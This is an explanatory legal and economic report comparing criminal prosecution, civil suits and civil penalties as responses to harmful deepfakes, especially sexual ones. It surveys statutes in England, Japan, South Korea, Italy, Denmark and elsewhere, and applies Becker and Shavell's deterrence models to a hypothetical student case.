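# Criminal and civil liability for harmful synthetic media: which deters better

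## What are criminal and civil liability, and which synthetic media do harm?

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, video or recording of a real person doing or saying something that did not happen. A sexual deepfake shows the person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. Governments respond to harmful deepfakes with criminal liability, under which the state prosecutes the wrongdoer and a court can impose a fine or prison. They also use civil liability, under which the injured person sues and a court can order the wrongdoer to pay them money, called damages. Many countries use both, and some have added intermediate forms of liability.

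### One fake, two routes

Suppose a university student, Tom, copies photographs of a classmate, Anna, from her social media page. He feeds them into a nudification tool, an app or website that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and posts the result on a public website. Both students are adults. If Anna were under 18, separate laws on indecent images of children would apply.

If Anna goes to the police, the state runs the case. Police officers look for evidence, a prosecutor decides whether to charge Tom, and the public pays for both. Anna may testify, but she usually cannot insist that the case go ahead. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, shows how much the definitions of the offences vary, and with them what the prosecutor has to prove. In England and Wales, it is a crime to intentionally create an intimate image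 of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The Irish offence covers distribution, and the prosecutor must also show that the defendant meant to cause harm or was reckless about it. In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish such an image, or to threaten to, with a maximum of two years in prison.

Anna can also sue, whether or not a prosecutor acts, because the same act can be both a crime and a tort (a civil wrong). She has to find a lawyer and usually pay one. Chesney and Citron (2019) pointed out in *Deep Fakes*, an early survey of the legal options, that victims usually bear the heavy costs of a civil claim. Victims also have to find out who made the fake without the investigative powers of the police, and a lawsuit can draw more attention to the picture they want people to forget.

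Criminal and civil courts require different amounts of proof. A prosecutor has the state's resources and the defendant may lose his freedom, so the court can convict only if it is sure of his guilt "beyond reasonable doubt". The parties to a civil case are, in theory, more evenly matched, so the claimant has to show only that her account is more likely than not to be true. The usual English name for this standard is the balance of probabilities (Open University, *Different levels of proof*). If the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that Tom, and not his flatmate, posted the picture, Anna would win her civil suit, but the prosecutor would fail to convict him.

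What she has to prove to that standard depends on the tort. An obvious candidate is defamation, which means making a statement to others that damages a person's reputation. In most countries the statement must also be false. Some countries also punish defamation as a crime, known as criminal defamation. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, applies the American rules to a case much like Anna's and concludes that the victim would often have a good claim. A picture can be a statement of fact, and a convincing fake nude conveys that Anna posed for it. People who know her can tell that it is about her. Showing it to one other person counts as publication. The law also requires fault, which for a private individual means at least carelessness about the truth and for a public figure means knowing or reckless falsehood. Tom meets even the higher standard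 because he made the picture himself and knows it is fake. The last requirement is harm, which many American courts presume when the defamation is written or pictorial, while others may require proof of an economic loss such as a lost job offer. A friend who reposts the picture knowing it is fake can be liable as if he had been the first to publish it.

Tom pays any criminal fine to the state. If Anna wins a civil suit against him, the damages go to her, and in several countries a civil court can also order platforms to take the picture down. She may be unable to collect the damages if Tom is judgment-proof, meaning he is too poor or too hard to reach for an order to pay to have any effect.

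### Forms in between

A civil penalty is a sum that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to the state without a criminal conviction, usually in a case brought by a regulator. Australia has used one against a maker of sexual deepfakes. In *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)*, Justice Longbottom (2025) found that Anthony Rotondo had posted 12 deepfakes of six people who lived in Australia, and ordered him to pay A$343,500. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, brought the case after the people in the images or their representatives complained. The Commissioner had to prove it only on the balance of probabilities, though the court took account of how grave the allegations were. Rotondo had to pay the penalty to the Commonwealth of Australia and cover the regulator's legal costs, but the orders gave the six people no money.

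Lawyers disagree about how civil such a penalty is. Longbottom followed the orthodox Australian view that criminal penalties serve retribution and rehabilitation, while civil penalties exist mainly to secure compliance with the law. The foreword to *Civil Penalties in Australia* (2025), which the High Court of Australia hosts on its website, rejects this view, arguing that civil penalties are punishment and that the line between civil and criminal punishment is "illusory". The Australian parliament's human rights committee takes a middle position in its *Guidance Note 2* (2014). A civil penalty cannot include prison and is not a criminal offence in Australian law, but the committee is likely to treat it as criminal for human rights purposes if it aims to punish or deter and applies to the general public. The rule that Rotondo broke seems to fit that description, since it binds anyone who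 posts intimate images online and its penalties are meant to deter. If the committee did treat the penalty as criminal, the government would have to explain why the lower civil standard of proof is compatible with the presumption of innocence. That lower standard makes civil penalties convenient for regulators, but it is also the main objection to them.

Punitive damages also blur the line between civil and criminal liability. The victim sues and keeps the money, but the court sets the sum above her loss to punish the wrongdoer and deter others. Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, suggests a reason to award them for sexual deepfakes. A deepfake of a politician, for example, also harms other women who see what happens to women in public life, and ordinary damages don't account for that harm. Whether a victim should collect money for harm to other people is open to argument, but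 the extra money gives her a reason to bring a case that might otherwise cost more than it returns.

In some countries a victim can also claim damages inside a criminal trial, so that one court decides both punishment and compensation. In a criminal defamation case in Sardinia in 2024, the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, sought 100,000 euros from a father and son whom she accused of making a sexual deepfake of her and uploading it to an American pornography site. Such claimants rely on the state's investigation, but their claims depend on a prosecution going ahead.

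### What harmful synthetic media do

*Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* cites research which found that 98 per cent of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99 per cent of those targeted women or girls. The research counted only videos, so it gives little information about how often people fake voices or still pictures. Victims of sexual deepfakes have given up professional opportunities, withdrawn from social media and considered suicide.

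Other fakes make a false claim about a person without any sexual content. A video might show a job applicant stealing from a shop or a company director shouting racist abuse. Chesney and Citron gave the example of a young athlete whose rival releases a fake just as professional teams are choosing players. The teams pass him over and fill their places before anyone exposes the video. Damages can in principle compensate for this kind of loss because it can be measured in money.

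Faked political speech is harder to address through either criminal or civil liability. In 2018 an altered picture circulated as genuine, appearing to show Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tearing up the US Constitution. In the original, it was a shooting target. González had a personal grievance, but the picture also damaged public debate about guns, and no one can sue over that damage. Satirists also use the same techniques lawfully. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that speech does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false, and American courts have repeatedly struck down laws against lying in elections.

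With impersonation for fraud, the main victim is the person who believes the fake. Alexandra Koch-Skiba, head of the complaints office at the German internet industry association eco, distinguishes people harmed by manipulated content about themselves from people harmed because they take a fake for genuine and act on it. If a cloned voice persuades an accountant to transfer money, the firm loses the money, and the owner of the voice may never find out. Even in the United States, the constitution does not protect fraud as speech. Lawmakers can therefore punish this kind of deception with little worry about restricting lawful expression, and this report discusses it below only for contrast.

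### Reputation, privacy and sexual dignity

If Tom writes "AI-generated" across the picture before he posts it, Anna's defamation claim is much weaker, because no one who reads the label will think that she posed for it.

The leading English case predates deepfakes. In the early 1990s the *News of the World* printed pictures that put the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* on near-naked bodies in pornographic poses. The article explained that the makers of a computer game had produced the images without the actors' knowledge, and condemned them for it. The actors argued that some readers would look only at the headlines and photographs. As Tan (1995) reported in *Libel cannot be based on just the headlines*, the House of Lords, then the highest British court, rejected the argument because a court has to consider the publication as a whole, as an ordinary, reasonable reader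 would. The barristers' chambers 5RB concludes in its summary, *Charleston & Smith v News Group Newspapers Ltd*, that a claim is unlikely to succeed where a caption makes the alteration clear. A Florida appeal court had reached a similar result in 1983, in a case over a doctored photograph of a man making an obscene gesture.

George (2024), in *Defamation in the Time of Deepfakes*, disagrees. She argues that a label tells viewers how the picture was made but doesn't change its meaning, because a photorealistic image still purports to reveal the victim's body and sex life. This fairly describes how such pictures affect people, but courts would have to find a false statement of fact where the publisher has disclaimed it, and the English and Florida decisions suggest they would not. Anna has a better chance if the label was too small to notice or if somebody reposted the picture without it.

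Synthetic media can harm the person depicted even when viewers know it is fake. One of the six people in the Rotondo case told the regulator that the video of her was clearly fake and that she felt "violated, vulnerable and completely without agency". Clare McGlynn, a law professor who gave expert evidence, said that the harm comes from people sharing and viewing the images, not only from their being misled. The court had no direct evidence of loss from the victims beyond their complaints, so Longbottom inferred that they were likely to have suffered hurt and distress. In survey evidence that Keren-Paz cites, respondents regarded even labelled deepfakes as harmful and deserving of punishment. A known fake may also do some damage to a person's reputation. In experiments by Daniel Wegner, the statement that a girl did *not* slap her little brother lowered people's opinion of her about as much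 as the statement that she did.

An unlabelled fake injures three interests together, while a labelled one can injure some without the others. One of these interests is reputation, or what other people think of Anna, which defamation law protects against false statements of fact. Even for an unlabelled fake, defamation can be an awkward basis for a claim, because some courts ask whether the community *should* think less of a person, and a judge may not want to endorse the view that a woman who poses naked deserves contempt. The *Michigan Law Review* note warns that victims would then go without compensation for a real injury because the prejudice behind it is unjustified.

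Privacy is a person's control over who sees their body and intimate life. Keren-Paz argues that a false picture of someone's body intrudes on their privacy as a true one would, just as every variant of a private gene is also private. English law largely accepts that false information can be private, but American law accepts this less readily. Chesney and Citron doubted that a deepfake made from a public photograph discloses a private fact. Even so, a 14-year-old who sued a classmate over a fake in New Jersey in 2024, apparently the first American civil suit of its kind, relied on privacy torts and statutes and did not plead defamation. Keren-Paz would extend privacy to labelled fakes too, but only provisionally, because a labelled fake is closer to an opinion about the person.

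Sexual dignity is a person's interest in not having others use their likeness as a sexual object. Some lawyers treat it as part of privacy, but an image can injure it without revealing a secret or deceiving a viewer. The injury requires only a lack of consent, so statutes about consent protect sexual dignity most directly. The Australian act covers any intimate image that "depicts, or appears to depict" a person. Rotondo argued that his images were not defamatory and that the victims should have to win defamation suits before he could face a penalty. Longbottom rejected both arguments because whether the images were defamatory was irrelevant.

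### How to compare the routes

Three tests serve for the comparison: deterrence, remedy for the victim, and cost to lawful speech.

General deterrence discourages other people from doing what Tom did, and specific deterrence discourages Tom from doing it again. A penalty can achieve one without the other. For example, it may deter many students who read about it but not an offender who has nothing to lose. The eSafety Commissioner had general deterrence in mind when announcing, in *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*, that the case "sends a strong message", but it takes evidence to establish whether the penalty deterred anyone.

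Remedy covers what the victim gets, such as compensation or removal of the picture, and what she must spend and endure to get it.

Laws against synthetic media suppress lawful speech mostly through the chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech for fear of legal trouble. For example, a cartoonist might drop a plainly satirical video of a minister because a prosecutor could misread it. Chesney and Citron thought that a general ban on deepfakes would have this effect even if prosecutors had to prove intent to deceive and serious harm. Fakes also silence people. In 2018 a sexual deepfake of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread, apparently to stop her criticism of the government. She went to hospital with palpitations and anxiety, and later wrote that she had censored herself "quite a bit". Any assessment of a law's effect on speech has to weigh the speech it suppresses against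 the speech that victims give up when the law fails to protect them.

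## Where is damage to reputation a crime, and where is it a civil wrong?

Most countries still treat defamation as a crime. UNESCO counted at least 160 that did so in 2022. In these countries, which include South Korea, Japan, Germany, Italy and India, a victim can usually go to the police and sue as well. England and Wales have abolished the crime, so victims there can only sue, and the United States comes close to that position.

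### Five criminal statutes

The five countries define the offence differently. South Korea and Japan punish people who damage someone's reputation publicly by alleging facts, and South Korean courts can treat a remark to one listener as public if the listener was likely to pass it on. German law covers any factual claim that could bring a person into contempt. Italian law requires the speaker to reach at least two people in the victim's absence. The Indian code expressly includes "visible representations", and a speaker can be guilty without intending harm if they had reason to believe that the statement would harm someone's reputation. A convincing fake video could meet any of these definitions.

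| Country | Longest prison term | When truth is a defence | The victim's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2 years for a true statement, 5 for a false one; online, 3 and 7 if the aim was to disparage | If the speaker acted solely in the public interest | Can stop the case, but need not start it |
| Japan | 3 years | If the matter is of public interest and the speaker acted solely for the public's benefit | Must file a complaint |
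| Germany | 2 years for a public statement that nobody can prove true; 5 for a deliberate public lie | Always, though the manner of saying it can still be a criminal insult | Must usually file a complaint |
| Italy | 3 years, for statements in the press or by other public means | Only in situations that the code lists | Must file a complaint |
| India | 2 years | If publication is for the public good | Must complain to a court |

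For these general offences, a court in any of the five countries can impose a fine instead of prison. Germany punishes defamation of politicians separately and more heavily, with a minimum of three months in prison for a damaging claim that could make their public work much harder. The South Korean entries describe the law as it stood in 2025.

True statements can be criminal defamation in South Korea and under Japan's Penal Code. An Indian defendant must prove both that the statement was true and that it served the public good. Italian law generally bars the accused from offering proof of truth, with exceptions such as accusations against public officials about their duties. Italian journalists can also rely on a right to report the news. Of the five countries, only Germany accepts truth alone as an answer to a defamation charge. But if a German court cannot establish whether a damaging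 claim is true, it can still convict the person who spread it.

South Korea is unusual in having an offence, with its own scale of penalties, for defamatory statements that the prosecutor accepts are true. Open Net Korea's *Open Net Welcomes the Proposal of Bills to Abolish Criminal Defamation* (2025), a statement by a digital rights group, lists four bills from the autumn of 2025 that would change this. Three would abolish the offence, either in the Criminal Act or in the separate law on online speech. The fourth, by Representative Shin Junghoon, would keep it only for significant facts about private life. That would preserve the best reason for having such a law, which is that someone who reveals a stranger's illness or sexual history can do serious harm without lying. Many other countries deal with that harm through privacy law. The UN Human Rights Committee recommended in 2015 that South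 Korea abolish the offence, and in 2023 that it consider decriminalising defamation altogether.

Most deepfakes, like the fake nude of Anna, show something that didn't happen, so the rules on truth as a defence matter less for them than for gossip. Those rules matter when someone uses AI to depict a real event. Suppose a manager gropes an employee at an office party, and she posts a synthetic video of it with his name, labelled as a reconstruction. In England, his libel claim would fail if she proved that he did it. In South Korea, she might also have to show that she published the video in the public interest, and a prosecutor could point to her anger as evidence that she didn't.

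The victim's control over a prosecution depends on the complaint rules. In Japan, Italy and India, a victim who fears that a trial would draw attention to the fake can keep the matter out of the criminal courts by not filing a complaint. But the police there also depend on her complaint, and she may not know that the picture exists. South Korean police can start a case without a complaint, but the victim can end it later, which gives the accused a strong reason to offer her a settlement. One of the 2025 bills would require a complaint from the outset in South Korea too.

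### Leaving reputation to the civil courts

England and Wales abolished criminal libel in January 2010, under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. Prosecutors had hardly used the offence for decades, and ministers argued that other governments were citing it to justify their own laws. A victim now sues under the Defamation Act 2013 and must show that the statement has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to her reputation. The publisher can defend the claim by proving that the statement was substantially true, so someone in Anna's position does not have to prove that she never posed for the picture.

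The United States has no general federal crime of defamation, and only a minority of states still have criminal defamation laws. In *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a district attorney who had publicly accused local judges of laziness and inefficiency. It held that a state can punish criticism of officials only if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

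New Hampshire's offence meets that condition because it covers only statements the speaker knows are false. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2022. Police had arrested the man who challenged it for writing online that the local police chief covered up for a corrupt officer, but they later dropped the charge. People who make deepfakes know their content is false, so the constitutional limits would seldom protect them from such a law. But they have little to fear from New Hampshire's version, which carries a modest fine and no prison.

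### Old offences against new fakes

Japanese police used defamation law against pornographic face-swap videos in 2020, when face-swapping software was spreading. The South China Morning Post reported that, in the second group of arrests that year, police detained three men suspected of putting the faces of famous actresses and singers on performers in pornographic films. The men had allegedly made 215 videos and sold access to them through a website. Gizmodo reported that the 2020 raids led to charges of defamation and copyright infringement. The charges show how the authorities interpreted the existing offences, but a reasoned judgment after a contested trial would be stronger evidence of what those offences cover.

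The copyright charge was possible because a face-swap starts from somebody else's film. Japan punishes copyright infringement with up to ten years in prison and defamation with up to three, so the men faced a longer maximum sentence for infringing the film owner's copyright than for defaming the woman whose face they had used.

Defamation is also an awkward fit for such videos. The offence requires an allegation of fact, and a customer who pays for a celebrity deepfake usually knows it is fake. A label creates the same difficulty for Anna's civil claim. A prosecutor can answer that the clips are realistic and spread beyond the site that sells them, to viewers who may think they are real.

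In two later celebrity cases the police used obscenity law. The Japan Times reported the October 2025 arrest of a man who had allegedly used generative AI to make about 20,000 sexual images of 262 women, earning 1.2 million yen. It was Japan's first crackdown on sexual deepfakes of celebrities made with generative AI. In January 2026 Tokyo police arrested another man who, they believe, had uploaded at least 2,200 fakes and earned about 11 million yen. Jiji Press' *Tokyo Police Arrest Man over Sexual Deepfakes of Celebrities* reports that he was arrested on suspicion of posting 14 obscene images. For an obscenity charge, prosecutors do not need a complaint from the woman or proof that anyone believed the fake. But the offence, which carries up to two years in prison, exists to protect public morals. The woman's lack of consent is not an element of it, so a consensual film could break the same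 law.

In August 2026, police arrested a 32-year-old man for allegedly making about 300 fake nudes of female athletes, some as young as 12, and posting roughly a third of them to social media groups. Tokyo Weekender reported that the authorities divided the case by the victims' ages. They used the law against child pornography for the girls, and pursued defamation for a woman now in her forties whose image was made from a photograph taken in her first year of middle school. They would have to prove both who made the image and that it legally depicts an identifiable real person.

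In June 2026 the Nagoya District Court sentenced a former teacher to three and a half years in prison for possessing AI-generated naked images of girls, among other acts. Jiji Press' *Japan Court Recognizes AI-Created Naked Girl Images as Child Porn* describes the case as the first to apply Japan's child pornography law to the possession of AI-generated sexual deepfakes. In August 2026 Japan still had no national offence aimed at sexual deepfakes of adults.

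Italy's prime minister also relied on an old offence, criminal defamation, when she pursued the two men in Sardinia. Neither criminal nor civil defamation law in any of these countries covers someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it on his own computer, because he hasn't shared it with anyone.

### New crimes for sexual deepfakes

Lawmakers have filled that gap with new offences, including in places that had stopped prosecuting libel. Ireland abolished criminal libel at the start of 2010, within days of England, and now punishes sharing intimate images, real or fake, with up to seven years in prison. England and Wales criminalised sharing sexual deepfakes in 2023 and creating them in 2025. The table shows the longest prison terms for fakes of adults in the main jurisdictions that Bailie compared for the Northern Ireland Assembly in August 2026.

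| Jurisdiction | Creating | Sharing | Threatening to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 6 months | 6 months; 2 years if meant to cause distress or for sexual gratification | 2 years |
| Ireland | – | 7 years | 7 years |
| Netherlands | 1 year | 2 years | – |
| South Korea | 7 years | 7 years | – |
| Australia, federal | – | 6 years; 7 if the sharer also made or altered the image | – |
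| Victoria | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| South Australia | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Canada | – | 10 years | 10 years |
| United States, federal | – | 2 years | 18 months |
| Texas | 1 year | 1 year | 6 months |
| Florida | 5 years | 5 years, for possession with intent to promote maliciously | – |

A dash means the briefing's summary gives no separate maximum, though other laws may still cover the conduct. The prison terms for England, for sharing in South Korea and for threats in the United States come from the statutes. Bailie gives two years as the maximum for the American act as a whole, but the act sets a lower maximum for threats that involve a fake of an adult.

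The maximum sentences are a poor guide to what offenders receive. Canada's ten years and Ireland's seven apply only to cases that prosecutors take to the higher courts, while in England the creation offence is tried only in the magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crime. Definitions also differ. Texas punishes threats only if the offender meant to coerce, extort, harass or intimidate someone. In South Australia, a threat counts if the offender intends to arouse fear or is recklessly indifferent to arousing it. New South Wales recently made it a crime to create an intimate image of a simulated person who represents a real one, which covers a body generated entirely by AI as well as an altered photograph. The maximum sentence for that offence is three years.

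South Korea goes furthest in punishing the audience for sexual deepfakes as well as their makers. Buying, saving or even watching one can bring up to three years in prison. The Netherlands also punishes possession, but with a maximum of one year.

Most of these offences depend on consent rather than reputation, so Tom may still commit the English offence of sharing even if he labels the picture "AI-generated". This helps to explain how a government can regard criminal libel as obsolete and still imprison people for sexual deepfakes. It can believe that courts should not jail people for damaging someone's reputation, and also that nobody may make sexual use of another person's body without permission.

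More of these offences are planned. A European Union directive on violence against women sets minimum standards for criminalising the sharing of sexual deepfakes without consent, including threats to share them. Member states have until June 2027 to comply. Scotland has consulted on an offence of creating intimate images. Northern Ireland's justice minister plans to amend a bill before the assembly to make it an offence to create, request, share or threaten to share sexual deepfakes.

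For other kinds of fake, countries remain largely divided over whether damage to reputation is a crime or a civil wrong. If someone fakes a video of a company director shouting racist abuse, the director can seek a prosecution for defamation in Seoul or Rome. In London the director can usually only sue, unless the video is part of a crime such as fraud or harassment. Italy and Denmark have both sought rules broader than a ban on sexual deepfakes, but one has chosen criminal liability and the other civil.

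### Italy's crime and Denmark's proposed right

Italy's general AI law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), made the unlawful distribution of deepfakes a crime. The new article 612-quater of the criminal code applies to anyone who passes on or publishes images, video or voices falsified or altered with AI, without the consent of the person depicted, and causes that person unjust harm. The material must also be capable of deceiving people about whether it is genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison. The victim normally has to file a complaint, but prosecutors can act alone in some cases, for example if the victim is a public authority targeted because of its functions.

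The harm need not be to reputation, so the article could cover a cloned voice that costs someone a contract. The article also makes the penalty depend heavily on the technique used. A man who writes on a public website that his neighbour is a thief faces at most three years for defamation, and the court can impose a fine instead. If he conveys the same lie with an AI-generated video, he faces up to five years, with no fine as an alternative under the article. A convincing video may well do more damage than a written accusation, but a skilled editor working without AI could do the same damage and fall outside the article. Fragasso (2025) notes that the law also introduced an aggravating circumstance that can apply to crimes in general and allows a heavier sentence when AI was used as an insidious means of committing one.

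Requiring deception leaves a gap that the English offence does not have, because a clearly labelled sexual deepfake may fool nobody. Italy's older offence of distributing sexually explicit images, in force since 2019, concerns material that was meant to stay private and carries one to six years in prison and a fine of 5,000 to 15,000 euros. In a bill published by the lower house of parliament in October 2025 (Camera dei deputati, 2025), deputies argued that existing measures did not fully cover the production and organised sharing of deepfakes and did not get them removed fast enough. France has dealt with labelled deepfakes by creating two offences. The general offence applies only where the artificial origin is neither obvious nor expressly mentioned, and a specific offence covers sexual deepfakes, according to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (European Commission's IP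 Helpdesk, 2026).

Denmark proposes to give everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of their own appearance and voice. Nine parties backed the plan in an agreement the Ministry of Culture published in June 2025. The government would put the right in the Copyright Act, beside a similar protection for artists' performances. Anyone who shared such an imitation without consent would infringe the right, even if the imitation was neither sexual nor damaging to the person's reputation. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a Swedish law firm's analysis of an earlier draft, explains that a breach would fall outside the act's criminal provisions and that victims would sue for damages. Defamation remains a crime in Denmark, with up to a year in prison for the basic offence, so the Danish arrangement is close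 to the reverse of the English one.

The draft exempts caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and criticism of power or society, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Courts would have to apply this exemption, and the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, concedes that the line will be hard to draw. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that someone had turned a photograph from Stampe's profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She found it deeply intrusive, even if the video ended with the word "satire" or came from a satirical page. Her example is the sort of political speech that the exemption exists to protect.

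Denmark's bill has been delayed repeatedly. Earlier versions would have taken effect on 31 March 2026 and then on 1 July. Stampe introduced the bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect around the turn of the year. It still needed parliament's approval then, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). Cyprus had already added a similar right to its copyright law in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

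Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights?*, call Denmark's proposal to use copyright law fundamentally flawed in both concept and purpose. Copyright traditionally rewards people for creating works, and nobody creates their own face in that sense. But using copyright law would let victims report an imitation to platforms as illegal content without first proving that it was defamatory. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes, however, that very large platforms would only have to block the material for users in Denmark, so people elsewhere could still watch it.

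## When should prison deter better than damages?

Italy's new offence carries a prison sentence for spreading harmful deepfakes, while Denmark's bill would make people who spread them pay damages. Economists have a general theory of when each threat works better. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary choice, in which people offend if they expect to gain more from the offence than from using their time and money elsewhere.

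Suppose that posting the fake nude of Anna is worth *g* to Tom, that he has a probability *p* of facing a sanction, and that the sanction would cost him *s*. If he cares only about the average outcome, the threat deters him when

*p* × *s* > *g*

For example, a 10 per cent chance of losing 5,000 deters him as much as a certain loss of 500. It would stop him if the fake were worth 400 to him, but not if it were worth 600.

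### Damages when most offenders escape

If every offender had to pay, damages equal to the harm would make each bear its full cost. When only a fraction *p* of offenders pay, the average payment falls to *p* times the damages. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, explains that a court can correct for this by setting damages equal to the harm divided by *p*. If half of all offenders escape, the damages should be twice the harm, and if three-quarters escape, four times.

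Suppose the picture does Anna 50,000 worth of harm, Tom has a 2 per cent chance of being held liable, and everything he owns is worth 10,000. For his expected cost to equal the harm, damages would have to be 50,000 ÷ 0.02, or 2.5 million. But Tom cannot lose more than he has, so his expected cost is only 2 per cent of 10,000, or 200. An award of 50,000 would therefore deter him as much as one of 2.5 million, which is why judgment-proof defendants are such a problem for civil law.

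The 2.5 million figure is higher than deterrence requires. Dividing harm by *p* suits activities like running a factory, where society wants the owner to weigh the damage against real benefits. Tom's enjoyment of the fake is not a benefit the law needs to protect. If the aim is only to stop him, the sanction has to exceed *g* ÷ *p*. If the fake is worth 500 to him, that means more than 25,000, which is far less than 2.5 million but still more than he owns. If it is worth only 100 to him, the sanction has to exceed 5,000, and the prospect of losing his savings would be enough to deter him. Damages can therefore deter a fairly poor person who has little to gain.

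Courts may also be unwilling to multiply damages in this way. In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999) asked 699 people eligible for jury service in Phoenix, Arizona, to set punitive damages in three injury cases against companies. In each case the victim had already won $200,000 in compensation. The researchers varied how often companies had to pay in such cases: one time in 100, one in 10 or one in 5. Under the formula, the punitive award should have been $19.8 million at the lowest rate and $800,000 at the highest. The average awards were about $894,000 and $1,012,000, which was not a statistically significant difference. The instructions mentioned deterrence but didn't tell the mock jurors to use the formula, so a judge who explained it might get a different result. Shavell expects resistance on grounds of fairness. For example, many people would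 think $20 a fair fine for littering, even if the low chance of being caught called for $200.

### What prison adds

Prison takes away Tom's freedom, which he has even if he has no money. Becker measures a prison term in money by adding the earnings a prisoner loses to the value he places on his freedom. Suppose Tom would find six months in prison, the maximum for creating a sexual deepfake in England, as bad as losing 40,000. If the chance of serving it is also 2 per cent, prison adds 800 to his expected cost and brings the total to 1,000. That is twice what the fake is worth to him, so he doesn't post it.

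The result depends on prison being as likely as paying damages. A prosecutor needs stronger proof than Anna does and may decline the case. If Tom's chance of prison is only 0.5 per cent, it adds 200 to his expected penalty, bringing the total to 400, and he goes ahead. Prison can deter Tom beyond what he could pay in damages, but a low probability weakens its effect just as it weakens the effect of damages.

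Becker and Shavell would both still use money first. A fine or an award of damages moves money from one person to another, while prison requires guards and buildings and takes up the prisoner's working time. Becker therefore argued for fines "whenever feasible". Shavell goes further and argues that the law should generally take all the money it can before imprisoning anyone. If an offender with $30,000 faces a $20,000 fine and two years in prison, the state could take the whole $30,000, shorten the sentence and deter him equally well at lower cost. Italy's deepfake article offers no fine as an alternative to prison, so it does not follow this order for wealthy offenders.

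If Tom were instead a company worth 10 million, it could pay the 2.5 million in damages, so even a 2 per cent chance of liability would give it an expected cost equal to the full 50,000 of harm. A company with an office and a bank account is also much easier to find than Tom. If its chance of having to pay were 50 per cent, damages of 100,000 would be enough. The state cannot imprison a company, although it can prosecute the managers. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, also find that when offenders differ in wealth, the best fine for the rich is higher than the best fine for the poor. The argument for relying on money fails for a company that keeps almost no assets, which may be as judgment-proof as Tom.

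### Who meets the conditions for prison?

Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, explained when the law needs sanctions other than money. The later restatement gives four conditions that favour them: the offender has few assets, is likely to escape, stands to gain a lot, or is likely to do great harm. Any of the first three can make the payment needed for deterrence more than the offender owns. The prospect of great harm makes it worth spending public money on prison to add the deterrence that payment can't provide. The table applies these conditions to four kinds of people and firms that might be behind a harmful fake. Its entries are judgements about typical cases.

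| | Few assets? | Likely to escape? | Much to gain? | Great harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous users | Often | Yes | Usually little, unless they sell the fakes | Yes, for sexual deepfakes |
| Teenagers | Yes | Less likely if the victim is a schoolmate | Rarely | Yes, for sexual deepfakes |
| Political operatives | Varies | Yes, if they work from abroad | Yes | Potentially, but spread across many voters |
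| AI firms | Not the large ones | Rarely, if they trade openly | Yes, from many users | Yes, in total |

The case for prison seems strongest for anonymous users, but the threat deters them little if they are rarely caught. If the chance of catching a user is 0.1 per cent, a prison term he considers as bad as losing 40,000 adds only 40 to his expected penalty. The criminal law may help more by giving the police powers to trace accounts than by imposing prison sentences. A law with long sentences would miss most of this advantage if it gave the police no time to investigate.

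Teenagers have almost no money, so damages mean little to them unless their parents pay. But victims can often work out who made the picture, and most teenagers who make one gain little beyond attention from friends. In theory, a moderate sanction is therefore enough to deter them, and it need not be prison. Shavell also discusses supervision, confinement to the home and public shaming, which can cost the state much less for the same amount of deterrence. Supervision and restrictions on movement are easier to defend than public shaming when a child's offence was to humiliate another child.

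Political operatives may value an election victory more than any damages they could be made to pay, so prison may deter them better if the courts can reach them. If they work for a foreign government that protects them, neither damages nor prison is much of a threat. In theory, deterrence does not justify punishing an offender whose gain outweighs even the heaviest sanction, because punishing him costs money and deters nobody like him. Prison might still stop him from repeating the offence.

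Large AI firms least meet the conditions under which prison deters better than damages, because they have assets and courts can find them. Whether damages can influence these firms is a separate question from what they should be liable for. A small nudification site run from abroad through a company with no assets resembles an anonymous user more than a large firm.

Shavell adds that sentences should give people who have already broken the law a reason not to do something worse, which economists call marginal deterrence. The Dutch maximum for sharing a sexual deepfake is twice the maximum for creating one, so someone who has made one risks a longer sentence by posting it. South Korea has the same maximum for both, so the maximum provides no such incentive, though judges can still give a longer sentence for sharing.

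### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the probability of a sanction has the same effect as doubling its severity, but research on crime suggests that real offenders respond more to probability than to severity. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the most important influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity.

Standard economic theory can explain why making punishment more severe may deter less than making it more likely. Becker inferred that offenders, on balance, like taking risks, because people who do will accept a small chance of a severe punishment more readily than a large chance of a mild one. Shavell points out that much of the pain of prison may come at the beginning, from the disgrace and shock of being there. A 20-year sentence would then be much less than four times as frightening as a five-year one.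 The US Office of Justice Programs gives criminals' ignorance of the penalties for particular crimes as another reason why increasing them is ineffective.

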